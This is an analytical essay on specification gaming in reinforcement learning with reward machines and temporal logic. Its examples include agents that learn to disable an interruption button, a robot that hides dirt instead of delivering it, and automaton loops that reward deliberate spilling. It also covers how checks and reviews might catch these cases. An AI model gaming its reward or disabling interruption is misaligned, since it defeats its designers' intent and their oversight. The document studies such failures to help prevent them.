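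Hindsight also plays a part, because DeepMind published the button environment in 2017 to illustrate this particular failure, and anyone writing a formula for it nine years later knows what to forbid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* anticipates this issue, saying that an agent trained by peeking at the hidden performance function would not count as progress. It also suggests teaching the agent that disabling an interruption mechanism carries a negative reward, which is the scalar version of the clause G ¬button. In a new environment, a designer would have to foresee such a button before writing either the penalty or the clause.

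In the 2017 experiments, a change to the learning algorithm also produced an agent that ignored the button. The researchers trained two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the unmodified task reward. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions once the researchers made sure that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it, not the action it had chosen.

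### A constraint without an automaton

Osei's cleaning gridworld of October 2026, where a robot hid dirt under rugs, provides some evidence about training without a formal specification. Osei supplied the missing information as a penalty in a scalar reward, with no automaton or formula. The penalised robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

The original reward lacked the information needed to distinguish covering dirt from delivering it to the bin. Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered every piece of dirt it stood on, and the other took dirt to the bin. Their average sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9, but their true scores, which count deliveries, were 0 and 3.6. An automaton whose only proposition was "this square looks clean" would have distinguished the two policies just as poorly.

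The penalty repairs this more thoroughly than it seems to at first. Osei proves an exact relation between the totals for an episode:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost.

Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin, or in the robot's grip when time runs out. The first and last of these each add 1 to the cost, and the robot can hold only one piece at a time, so nothing gets counted twice. The training reward subtracts twice the cost from the sensor gain. Leaving aside shaping and discounting, it therefore adds up to

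sensor gain − 2 × cost = deliveries − cost.

Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true reward during training. This accurately describes the code, but because of the identity, the penalised reward still contains the number of deliveries. The designer knew every way the sensor could give misleading readings and set a penalty for each. With that much knowledge, a scalar reward can express the true objective almost directly.

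The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the penalised robot also trained for longer (800 episodes, compared with 500 for the original) and was the only one given demonstrations of proper cleaning. Two more runs would have helped, one with only the penalty and one with only the demonstrations.

### Comparisons that come close

A proper test of automaton structure would encode the same information in an automaton and in a scalar reward, then measure gaming against a separate standard. No such experiment appears to have been published, though several studies hold part of the comparison fixed.

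Toro Icarte and colleagues come closest to giving the agents they compare equal information. Their baseline agent gets the same rewards as the others and sees the current state of the reward machine, but treats that state as another observation. A second agent uses the machine's structure. After each move, it works out the reward and next state the machine would have produced from each machine state, and learns from these imagined experiences as well as the real one. If the agent wanders into the office before fetching coffee, the baseline learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee, while the second agent also learns how to reach the office, which it will need later.

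The agent that exploits the automaton's structure outperformed the baseline in every experiment, but the scores were based on the automaton's own reward, so they couldn't be used to detect gaming. With tabular Q-learning, both methods converge on the best policies for that reward, so both would end up exploiting any loophole in it, though the agent that exploits the structure would probably do so sooner.

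Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, start from a shared list of requirements and vary how they combine them. One of their tasks is to drive a car round a track. The car must not hit the walls (safety), should complete a lap (target), and should keep to the centre, steer gently and stay within speed limits (comfort). The usual approach gives each requirement a fixed weight and adds them up. Theirs scores each requirement between 0 and 1 and multiplies that score by the scores of all the more important ones:

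Ψ(s) = Σ over requirements φ of (product of scores of requirements ranked above φ) × score of φ.

Comfort then doesn't count once the car has hit a wall. They compare the results using a separate measure that gives 1 for safety, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. They report that arbitrary fixed weights do harm.

This study comes closer to comparing formats than Bacchiani's does, although it includes no automaton. However, the optimal policies differ between the rewards it compares. Berducci and colleagues use Ψ only as a shaping potential, and prove that the best policies remain those of a base reward for reaching the target. A weighted sum has no such guarantee and can change which policy is best. Their separate measure relies on the same list of requirements, so it would catch a car that trades safety for comfort but not one that exploits something the list left out.

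In a newer comparison, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the designer. They had GPT-4o split robot tasks into stages and write a function that measures progress through them. The main competing method had the model write reward code for the whole task at once. On two of the harder tasks, the staged version succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, while the other methods stayed below 15 percent. However, the staged agent had extra help, because at every step it also received an encoded description of its current subtask, such as "grasp object". Zhang and colleagues measure success but don't examine whether the failed agents were exploiting their rewards or merely learning slowly.

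Experiments on agents alone may be unable to settle whether automaton structure reduces specification gaming. A reward machine is equivalent to a scalar reward on pairs of environment state and machine state, so fully matching the two formats makes them the same training problem. Any advantage of structure must therefore come from differences in what people write when they use each format. An informative experiment would give two groups of designers the same task description, ask one group for a scalar reward and the other for a reward machine, train agents on everything they produce, and score the agents on a measure that neither group has seen.

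### Satisfying a clause by never triggering it

An agent can also meet a formal specification through vacuous satisfaction. Many safety rules require a response only if a certain condition occurs, so an agent satisfies them if that condition never occurs.

Bacchiani studies it in FrozenLake, a standard grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The study adds an activation square and a reset square, and uses the specification

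F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset).

The last clause requires the agent, whenever it visits the activation square, to visit the reset square at that step or later. Two routes to the goal each take eight moves. One passes through the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so the usual figures can't distinguish them.

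To measure the difference, suppose that reset were impossible. The clause becomes G (act → false), which is the same as G ¬act. A successful run that would also satisfy this stricter formula never needed the reset. Writing φ for the original formula, φ⁺ for the stricter one and τ for a run of the policy π, the conditional vacuity score is

V(π) = Pr[τ satisfies φ⁺ | τ satisfies φ].

Suppose a policy satisfies the formula in 80 of 100 runs and visits the activation square in 20 of those 80. The other 60 satisfy the formula vacuously, so V is 60/80, or 0.75. V is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula, because it is calculated only from runs that do.

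A policy may have a high score only because no successful policy in that environment could score lower. Bacchiani therefore calculates the lowest score any sufficiently successful policy could have, which is 0 in FrozenLake. A second statistic, the excess, is a policy's score minus the average score of other trained policies with nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

Under the plain specification reward, the mean excess was +0.237, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.145 to 0.325. With shaping it was −0.165, and under the task reward −0.073, with an interval that includes zero. These averages are easier to understand as counts. The map is deterministic, so a policy that always takes the same route scores either 0 or 1. On that assumption, the published averages match the following:

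| Reward | Agents that avoided the activation square |
|---|---|
| Plain specification reward | 44 of 50 |
| Shaped specification reward | 24 of 50 |
| Task reward | 28 of 49 |

The study reports the figure of 44 differently, as the number of agents with a positive excess. The other two counts are reconstructions. One agent trained on the task reward is excluded because it never satisfied the formula.

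Agents trained on the plain specification reward were the least likely to step on the activation square, which makes the reset clause apply, even though their reward comes from a formula containing that clause. Only 6 of 50 did, compared with 21 of 49 under the task reward, which doesn't mention the square, and 26 of 50 when the specification reward was shaped. The formula gave agents no incentive to avoid the square, since it rewards both routes equally. The plain and shaped rewards also have identical best policies, so the reward must have influenced which of several equally good policies the learner found. A plausible reason is that an agent exploring at random sometimes steps on the square, reaches the goal without a reset and gets no reward, so the route that avoids the square looks better early in training.

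The finding held when Bacchiani scaled the rewards up and down tenfold, changed the learning settings and switched to another learning algorithm, but it comes from only one map. In a taxi environment, with five seeds per reward, every agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, regardless of its reward. In one version of the office world, about half of the policies left a given clause unused, and the choice of reward made no clear difference.

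### Is avoiding the trigger gaming?

Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards it, and to add tests that force the trigger to occur. The advice about tests is sound, because nobody knows whether an agent that has never visited the activation square would reset after visiting it. But a general preference for triggering clauses would be a mistake, because for many rules the designer wants the agent to avoid the trigger.

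An agent can satisfy a conditional rule vacuously by never triggering its condition, which is sometimes desirable and sometimes gaming. A robot told to clean up anything it spills satisfies the rule if it never spills anything, and its owner would welcome that. The specification for the larger Shield grid has a similar clause, which requires the agent to get away from the enemy after coming near it. Staying away throughout is even better. But a robot told to respond when a customer asks for help can also satisfy its rule by hiding in the stockroom so that nobody can ask, and this is clearly gaming.

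The two cases differ in whether the designer would be content if the trigger never happened. The designer would be content with no spills, but not with no customer requests, because the robot is there to serve customers. For some triggers, the answer depends on how the agent avoids them. A taxi that never needs maintenance because it drives gently is behaving well, but one that steers around the place where the warning would go off is not. Both satisfy the formula G (warning → F maintenance). In FrozenLake, the activation square has no meaning beyond the formula, so there is no fact about which route the designer intended.

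A designer who has thought about whether the trigger should occur can state that preference in the formula. Adding F act requires the trigger to occur at least once, and adding G ¬act forbids it. With neither, the specification allows both outcomes, and which one the agent learns depends on training. A vacuity score can reveal this, but someone who knows the rule's purpose has to judge the result.

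When the purpose is clear, trainers sometimes treat vacuous solutions as gaming. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications for programs, which a verifier then checks. A specification whose postcondition is just "true" always passes, as does one whose precondition is "false" and so never applies. Without a safeguard, these empty specifications can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. *SpecRL* gives them a reward of zero because they provide no information about the program.

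Scalar constraints have the same weakness. Osei proposes a stricter version of the cleaning experiment that stops the robot after K coverings or abandoned pieces. The identity guarantees that deliveries are at least the sensor gain minus K. A robot that stands still has no deliveries, no sensor gain and no cost, so it meets this guarantee.

### Finding out whether a clause affected training

Bacchiani proves that removing a vacuous clause, retraining and comparing the policies often fails to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose the full formula implies the weakened one, as it always does when the only change is to delete a requirement. If some policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weakened one with probability 1, so it is a best policy under both rewards. The two training runs may then produce the same policy, or different ones because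 they broke a tie differently, and a reviewer can learn little about the clause from either result.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from the reward machine papers, without training any agents. The specifications contain 4,526 places where a reviewer could weaken part of a formula. An automatic screen flagged 3,482 of them because the weakened formula matched the result of weakening another part, and 1,297 because the whole formula depends on that part. Some places were flagged for both reasons, and 631, or 14 percent, passed.

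A better experiment can still measure the influence of a specification. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 agents on a formula that requires a visit to the activation square and 50 on one that forbids it, so no policy can be best under both. The two groups visited sharply different squares, with a statistical distance of 0.618 between them, whereas differences between seeds alone would give at most about 0.026.

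The theorem also does not apply to Safe Interruptibility, because no policy there satisfies the full formula with probability 1. Deleting G ¬button changes the best policy from one that avoids the button to one that presses it, so retraining would be informative. But the automatic screen rejected every candidate in the study's own environments, including this one, probably because weakening any of "button", "¬button" or "G ¬button" leaves the same formula, F goal, which the screen counts as a coincidence between different parts. Some of the 3,482 flagged places in the published specifications may be equally harmless.

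## What does an agent do with a missing state or a wrong transition?

A competent learner finds the best policy for the reward machine it trains on, even if that machine contains mistakes. The coffee task is small enough to work out what that policy does. The table gives four mistakes a designer could plausibly make. In each machine, u₀ is the starting state, u₁ means the agent has coffee, and an event that matches no arrow leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward.

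| Mistake | Machine as drawn | Machine as intended |
|---|---|---|
| No decoration arrows | u₀ to u₁ on "coffee"; u₁ to accepting on "office", pays 1 | Also has arrows to rejecting on "decoration", from both u₀ and u₁ |
| No state for switching off the coffee machine | u₀ to u₁ on "coffee"; u₁ to accepting on "office", pays 1 | u₀ to u₁ on "coffee"; u₁ to u₂ on "switched off"; u₂ to accepting on "office", pays 1 |
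| Overlapping guards | u₁ to accepting on "office", pays 1; u₁ to rejecting on "decoration" | u₁ to accepting on "office and not decoration", pays 1; u₁ to rejecting on "decoration" |
| Repeatable bonus after a spill | u₀ to u₁ on "coffee", pays 0.5; u₁ to u₀ on "spilled"; u₁ to accepting on "office", pays 1 | u₁ to u₂ on "spilled"; u₂ to u₁ on "coffee", pays 0; other arrows as drawn |

### Arrows and states that the designer forgot

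Without the decoration arrows, the agent loses no reward for breaking a decoration. As in the earlier office example, it therefore always takes the ten-step route across a decoration instead of the fourteen-step route that avoids decorations.

A designer may also forget only one of the two arrows. If the arrow from u₁ is missing, the agent has to avoid decorations until it has the coffee, but can walk through them afterwards. Larger machines need more arrows. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a task in which the agent delivers both coffee and mail, which requires four unfinished states and therefore four decoration arrows. A scalar reward needs only one penalty term for the same rule. A temporal-logic formula needs only the clause G ¬decoration, and the translation software adds the arrows in every state. For a rule that applies throughout the task, a hand-drawn automaton therefore gives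 the designer more chances to forget something than either alternative.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to switch off the coffee machine before leaving. Switching it off takes two steps, and the office is ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, counting from the moment the agent has coffee, leaving at once is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and switching the machine off first is worth 0.95¹², or 0.54, so the agent always leaves it on. No new transition between the existing states can fix this, because u₁ covers both an agent that has switched the machine off and one that hasn't. The designer needs either a third state or a proposition that is true when the machine is off at the moment of delivery. With that proposition, two states and the guard "office and machine off" are enough.

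If the designer writes the task as a formula, the clause G (coffee → F off) requires "off" to eventually hold whenever "coffee" does, and the translation software creates the states that track this requirement. The agent can't satisfy the clause by never fetching coffee, since the task requires it to fetch coffee. But if the designer forgets the clause, the software won't create those states.

### Arrows that overlap or pay twice

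Adding the decoration arrows can introduce a new mistake, because several propositions can be true at the same step. If a decoration stands in the office, the label {office, decoration} satisfies two guards in u₁, one leading to the accepting state and one to the rejecting state. The definition allows only one next state for each label, so the program that runs the machine has to pick one, for instance by taking the first arrow in its list. With that rule, the agent's behaviour depends on the order of the arrows. If the office arrow comes first, the agent earns 1 for a delivery that breaks a decoration; otherwise it earns nothing.

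Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with the guard "office and not decoration". The first arrow needs similar care if a coffee machine might stand in the office. The formula F (coffee ∧ F office) counts a single visit to such a square as a delivery, because "eventually" includes the present step. An arrow from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee" pays nothing for that visit and waits for another office label. To match the formula and the decoration rule, the designer needs two arrows from u₀:

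- "coffee and not office and not decoration" leads to u₁.
- "coffee and office and not decoration" leads to the accepting state and pays 1.

With three propositions, each state must handle 8 possible labels, and with the eight propositions of the full office world, it must handle 256. On a grid where each square carries at most one marking, most of these labels never occur, so a mistake in handling them has no effect. Such a mistake is more likely to affect a physical robot that reads its sensors once a second, because the robot can break a vase and enter the office between two readings, which puts both events in one label.

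The spill arrow describes the task correctly, because an agent that has spilled its coffee needs to fetch more. But the arrow leads back to u₀, where the agent can again earn the 0.5 bonus for collecting coffee. As the earlier milestone calculation showed, a two-state machine normally gives this bonus only once.

Suppose the agent can spill the coffee on purpose, and that spilling and refilling takes four steps. Counting from the first coffee, an agent that does this forever earns

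0.5 × (1 + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁸ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.8145) ≈ 2.70.

Delivering at once is still worth 1.10. The agent never switches to delivering because, after each refill, leaving for the office is worth 0.60, while spilling once more and then delivering is worth 0.8145 × 1.10, or about 0.89. Spilling forever is worth more than delivering whenever the cycle takes eleven steps or fewer.

Potential-based shaping over the automaton's states removes the incentive. Replace the bonus with a potential of 0 in u₀ and 0.5 in u₁. The agent now receives 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 on collecting the coffee, 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025 for each step on which it keeps the coffee, and −0.5 when it spills. If it spills on the second step after collecting, the cycle is worth

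0.475 − 0.95 × 0.025 − 0.95² × 0.5 = 0.475 − 0.02375 − 0.45125 = 0.

The total is zero no matter when the spill happens, so looping forever is worth nothing, while delivery is still worth 0.60. The potential has to replace the bonus, because if the designer keeps both, shaping preserves the faulty machine's best policy, which is to spill forever. Another solution is the machine in the last row of the table, whose extra state, u₂, records that the agent has no coffee but has already received the bonus.

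### What software can find on its own

Camacho and colleagues define a reward machine as a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that produces an output on every transition. Engineers have long tested such machines in hardware and software, and several of their checks can be run without knowing what the designer wanted.

The simplest check looks for unreachable states. A program marks u₀, follows every arrow out of it whose guard some label can satisfy, marks the states it reaches, and repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no more. Any unmarked state is unreachable, usually because an arrow is missing or points to the wrong place. For example, if a designer draws the coffee arrow from u₀ back to u₀, u₁ and the accepting state become unreachable. When the same search is run backwards from the accepting state, the unmarked states are those from which the agent cannot finish the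 task. A rejecting state should be among them, but any other state is suspicious. This check finds nothing wrong with any of the four faulty coffee machines.

To find overlapping guards, a program checks each pair of arrows leaving a state for a label that satisfies both guards. For "office" and "decoration" in u₁, it finds {office, decoration}, which exposes the mistake in the third row of the table. To find gaps, it searches for a label that satisfies none of the guards on the arrows leaving a state.

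The gap check never finds anything under the usual drawing convention, where unmentioned events leave the state unchanged or each state has an "else" arrow, as in *ARM-FM*, because every label already has an outcome. This convention stops designers from accidentally rewarding a second visit to the coffee machine, but it also hides forgotten arrows. A stricter tool could require an explicit outcome for every label. For the machine without decoration arrows, it would list four undecided labels in u₀, namely {}, {office}, {decoration} and {office, decoration}. The designer might notice from that list that decorations had been forgotten. But "decoration" would appear only if the designer had already declared it as a proposition, and with eight propositions the list would have 128 entries.

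A third check treats the machine as a graph with a reward on each arrow and searches for loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. It finds the loop from u₀ to u₁ and back through the spill arrow, which adds up to 0.5. The method that Toro Icarte and colleagues use to compute potentials could also reveal such loops, though they don't propose this use. It treats each arrow as one step and calculates the highest discounted total reward from each state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the starting state of the spill machine gets a value of 5.13, although collecting the coffee and delivering it without a spill is worth only 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45.

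Someone still has to decide whether a rewarded loop is a mistake. In one task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated cheetah receives a reward of 1,000 each time it completes a lap between two points, so repeating the loop is the task. That machine also subtracts a penalty for large forces, which depends on the agent's actions, so you can't tell from the diagram alone whether going round the loop yields a net positive reward.

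### Comparing two versions of a machine

Software can also find every difference between two versions of a machine. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda, 2026) describes the standard method. The program runs both machines on the same inputs and tracks the pair of states they are in. If their outputs differ, it moves to a separate end state. The inputs along any path from the starting pair to this end state distinguish the machines. If no such path exists, the machines are equivalent, even if their diagrams look different.

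Take the coffee machine without decoration arrows and a corrected version with them:

| Label | State without the arrows | Payment | State with the arrows | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee} | u₁ | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| {decoration} | u₁ | 0 | rejecting | 0 |
| {office} | accepting | 1 | rejecting | 0 |

The machines enter different states at the second label, but their rewards differ only at the third. A reviewer can see from this sequence exactly what the edit changed, without comparing the diagrams. However, the program can't determine which version is right, and it compares rewards, not incentives. If one version adds potential-based shaping, the program reports a difference at almost every step, even though both versions have the same optimal policies.

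### What software needs from a person

None of these checks can show that the decoration arrows or the switch-off state are missing. Two designers could submit the same two-state diagram for the coffee task. One works in an office where nobody minds about the decorations and the coffee machine switches itself off, so the diagram is correct. The other needed both rules but forgot them. A program that receives only the diagram must give both designers the same answer, so it either misses the second designer's mistakes or reports nonexistent mistakes to the first.

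The program can also check the reward machine against a requirement that someone supplies. "Never break a decoration", for example, is an automaton with two states, "nothing broken" and "something broken". The program runs it alongside the reward machine and searches for a label sequence that ends in both "accepting" and "something broken". It finds {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}. Given the requirement that the agent switch the coffee machine off before delivery, it finds {coffee}, {office}. A designer who has forgotten a rule won't supply it as a requirement either, so this check is most useful when the requirements come from elsewhere, such as a colleague or a list of rules for every robot in the building.

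An expert can help correct a machine by judging particular examples instead of stating a general requirement. Nguena Timo and colleagues test a procedure that starts from a faulty machine and adds alternative transitions to represent plausible mistakes. Each combination of transitions gives a candidate machine, and their four-state example has 256 candidates. The procedure finds an input sequence on which two candidates disagree, asks an expert for the correct output, and deletes every candidate that gives a different one. It repeats this until all the remaining candidates behave the same way.

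The researchers used a known correct machine in place of the expert. The procedure repaired all 15 faulty machines with five states and all 26 with ten. It needed up to 30 questions for a five-state machine and up to 89 for a ten-state one, although no question was longer than five inputs. The perfect success rate is weak evidence that the procedure works well, because the researchers made sure that the correct machine was always among the candidates. To do this, they had to add transitions for 4 of the 15 smaller machines and 12 of the 26 larger ones, although they describe this as happening "only a few times".

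The procedure adds transitions but no states, so it could not have repaired the coffee machine that lacks a switch-off state. Engineers can compute a related test called a checking sequence, which is a single input sequence whose correct outputs prove that a machine is right. The proof assumes that the correct machine has no more states than the one under test, so a machine that is missing a state may still pass.

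### Looking at example runs

A designer who has forgotten a rule may still recognise a run that breaks it. Some tools therefore generate and display example runs that satisfy a specification. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used one called STL Debugger, which some of them had helped develop. They were writing formulas that recognise dangerous situations on motorways, in a temporal logic for continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Their early definition of "danger" was too loose, and the tool generated an example that satisfied it even though the two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other. They replaced the definition with one based on safe braking distance.

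After editing a formula, the user can also ask the tool for an example of what the edit excluded, which is a run that satisfies the old formula but not the new one. This is the formula equivalent of comparing two automata.

Another early mistake in the project resembles a missing state. Many of the formulas describe a car staying in its lane until danger arises. Such a formula is true immediately if danger is present at the start, so recordings that began with two cars already too close satisfied most of the formulas without any manoeuvre. Reimann and colleagues fixed this by requiring a period without danger first. In an automaton, this would be an extra state before the others.

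Their account is a report from experienced users who also built the tool, and they didn't compare it with ordinary reading. The coffee task suggests one reason why examples could fail. Assume at most one event per step. The machine without decoration arrows then pays for seven different label sequences of two or three steps, and only two of them include a decoration:

- {coffee}, {office}
- {coffee}, {}, {office}
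- {coffee}, {coffee}, {office}
- {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}
- {}, {coffee}, {office}
- {office}, {coffee}, {office}
- {decoration}, {coffee}, {office}

A tool that displays the shortest example shows {coffee}, {office}, which looks fine to a designer thinking about decorations. The same example could expose the missing switch-off state, because the designer may notice that nobody turned the machine off. To expose the missing decoration transitions, the tool could generate at least one rewarded run for each proposition. It could also calculate and display the best route on the real map. That route crosses a decoration, so the designer would see the problem before training begins.

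### Machines written by language models

Designers increasingly leave the specification of the automaton to a language model. In an early example, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, asked ChatGPT to translate an English description of an office task into a formal language, from which they built the automaton. The task was to deliver exactly one item of mail without breaking a decoration. They report no error rate for the translation. They explain that designers might want help because a reward machine for a task that involves counting needs separate states for each possible count, and they found the large machines in their experiments difficult to specify and verify.

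Two papers from 2026 measure how often the models make mistakes. Nguena Timo and colleagues generated random machines with five inputs and two outputs, described each one in English with one sentence per transition, and asked GPT-4o to reconstruct it. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) gave the newer Gemma-4-31B twelve short task descriptions, such as "Place the cube into the drawer", ten times each. The model had to invent suitable propositions and then write the reward machine. A second test supplied the propositions.

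| Test | Faulty machines |
|---|---|
| Nguena Timo and colleagues, 5 states, three batches | 1, 2 and 5 of 30 |
| Nguena Timo and colleagues, 10 states, two batches | 7 and 9 of 30 |
| Nguena Timo and colleagues, 5 states, new prompt | 15 of 30 |
| Nguena Timo and colleagues, 10 states, new prompt | 26 of 30 |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues, model invents the propositions | 6 of 120 |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues, propositions supplied | 0 of 120 |

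GPT-4o's error rate varies too much with the prompt to give a single figure, but the results show that larger machines are harder. These rates probably overstate how often current models would err on realistic tasks, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the random machines lack any context that could help a model notice a mistake.

The kinds of mistake matter more for reviewers. In one batch of ten-state machines, the average machine had 1.1 faults among its 50 transitions: 0.43 missing transitions, 0.33 wrong target states, 0.27 wrong outputs and 0.07 extra transitions. The checks for gaps and overlaps would find the missing and extra transitions, a little under half of the faults. The rest leave a well-formed machine that does the wrong thing, so reviewers have to compare the machine with the description to find them. In a reward machine where unmentioned events leave the state unchanged,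 the checks would not find missing transitions either.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) finds both kinds of mistake in automata that language models wrote for textbook exercises. Some had unreachable states, which a search of the diagram reveals. Others accepted strings that they should have rejected, which a reader can notice only by knowing the exercise. For example, one exercise asked for an automaton that accepts strings that start with "b" and end with "ab", but the model's automaton accepted strings ending in "ba".

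Language models can also use corrections, but they need specific ones. GPT-4o repaired every machine when Nguena Timo and colleagues told it exactly which transitions were wrong, but it repaired none of the seven faulty ten-state machines when they gave it input sequences with the correct outputs. Example runs may therefore be more useful to a person, or to a program that eliminates candidate machines, than to the model that wrote the machine.

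In the first test by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, all six faulty machines were malformed. The other 114 gave the same result as an expert's machine on every possible label sequence, so no run produced a valid machine with the wrong meaning. Twelve tasks are too few to conclude that this never happens. The researchers trained their agents on the expert-written machines rather than the model's drafts, so they didn't observe how an agent behaves under a faulty draft.

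The test measures how accurately the model translates descriptions that already contain the rules that matter. One description tells the agent to visit a red, a blue and a green object in order, "but always avoid triangles". If the writer had forgotten to mention triangles, a perfect translation would have produced an automaton with no transition for them, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid them.

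## What happens when propositions are loosely defined or wrongly detected?

A reward machine with correct states and transitions can still reward the wrong behaviour, because its transitions depend on which events the labelling function detects. If the label contains "coffee", the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ even if the agent has no coffee.

### Loose definitions and faulty detectors

A loosely defined proposition can be true when what the designer wanted has not happened. In the office grid, "coffee" is true when the agent stands on the coffee machine's square, which counts as collecting coffee in that small world. Suppose a company keeps this definition for a real robot that needs three steps to fill a cup. The office is ten steps from the machine, and the discount factor is 0.95. Counting from the robot's arrival at the machine, leaving at once is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and filling the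 cup first is worth 0.95¹³, or 0.51. The best policy is therefore to touch the square and deliver an empty cup, even though the position sensor is never wrong.

The designer could instead define "coffee" as "there is coffee in the cup" and use a camera to check. This definition is right, but the camera may mistake an empty brown cup for a full one. The robot claw that hovered between the camera and the object earned reward through the same kind of detection error.

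People usually test a detector by labelling some recordings by hand and counting how often the detector agrees. This exposes the camera's errors, but the position sensor gets a perfect score if the labellers apply the same loose definition. Better sensors and more training data don't fix a loose definition either, so someone has to notice that the proposition can be true while the cup is empty.

An automaton's memory makes some detection errors last longer. For example, a scalar reward could give the agent 1 for arriving at the office while the camera detects coffee. If the episode ends on the first arrival, an agent with an empty cup gets this reward only if the camera is wrong on that step. Under the reward machine, one false detection at any earlier step is enough, because the machine moves to u₁ and stays there. The memory also preserves errors that hurt the agent, since a single false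 detection of a broken decoration moves the machine permanently to the rejecting state.

### Random errors after training

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured how trained agents perform when their labels become unreliable. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds, using correct labels and handcrafted reward machines, until the agents succeeded in every test episode. They then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes while a program altered labels at random. At a noise level of 10 percent, the program had a 10 percent chance of altering each label, either by removing one proposition or by replacing it with another.

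In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat the cookie. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room, sometimes with an arrow, indicates which symbol the agent has to go to and in which room. The agent can see only the room it is in.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
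| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Most altered labels do no harm. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, and at the 10 percent noise level, about 98 percent of episodes that long contain at least one altered label. Yet 84 percent of episodes at that noise level succeed, because an error matters only if it triggers a transition out of the current machine state or hides an event that should have triggered one.

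When an error does matter, it can ruin the whole episode. In every SymbolWorld failure, the agent went to the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti explain that if the program alters the label just as the agent first reads its instructions, the machine moves to the branch for a different task. The agent then pursues the wrong goal even if every later label is correct.

These agents had finished learning before the errors began, so they had no opportunity to exploit the errors. The experiment measures how fragile the agents are, but provides little evidence about gaming.

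### Agents that misjudge their own progress

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained agents that had to rely on an imperfect detector from the start. A mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, where the episode ends. The robot can't tell gold from less valuable minerals and has only an estimated probability that each square contains gold. It earns a reward of 1 for delivering real gold and loses 0.05 for each move.

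The paper compares several ways of using the estimates. With thresholding, the agent treats any probability of at least 0.5 as a yes and anything lower as a no. With independent belief updating, it keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these after every dig, treating each dig as if it were independent of the others.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the same work, illustrates the flaw in the second method with a numerical example. Suppose the estimated probability that a square contains gold is 0.3. After one dig, the agent puts the probability that it has gold at 0.3. After two digs it puts it at 0.51, and after k digs at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which reaches 0.97 at ten digs. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the correct probability stays at 0.3 however often the agent digs there.

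In the 2022 experiment, thresholding handled small errors but failed once an error pushed the estimate for a square to the wrong side of 0.5. Independent belief updating did poorly overall, usually because the agent kept digging in the same square. A version that accounted for repeated digs giving the same result was much more robust.

The 2024 paper describes a cleaning robot that starts in the foyer of a house and earns a reward of 1 for leaving once three kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see the kitchen from the foyer. With independent belief updating, the robot wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. After ten steps in the foyer, it put the probability that each chore was done at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98. It therefore put the probability that all three were done at about 0.95, when the true probability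 was 1/27, or about 0.04.

A third task involves a traffic light that the agent can't see when it drives through the intersection in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so an agent that uses thresholding always concludes that it hasn't run a red light. Agents trained this way learned to reverse through the intersection, even when the light was red. Agents that used independent belief updating kept some probability on having broken the rule, so they waited for green.

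By the definition used here, such agents weren't gaming the reward, although the 2022 paper describes them as exploiting errors in their own model. Li and colleagues calculated all training rewards from correct labels, so the robot in the foyer received no reward for wandering. They also prove that when correct labels determine the reward, changing the detector doesn't change the optimal policy. The faulty estimates did, however, make the task harder to learn.

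A designer who has no correct labels might reward the robot whenever it estimates that the kitchen is clean. The same wandering would then earn the full reward, and a better learner would discover it sooner. So the effect of a bad detector depends on whether the agent only consults it or is also rewarded according to its output. In another of the 2024 tasks, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a certain colour, and the detector was least certain near the edge of the zone that counted as touching. Li and colleagues think that the agents dealt with this uncertainty by driving closer. Avoiding doubtful cases helps an agent that is rewarded for really touching the pillar, but an agent rewarded according to the detector's output may gain by looking for them.

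The most reliable method in the 2024 paper trains a recurrent neural network to predict the machine state directly from the whole history. Agents that used it did about as well as agents that had the true labels. But the training data must include correct machine states, which a designer with only noisy sensors doesn't have.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

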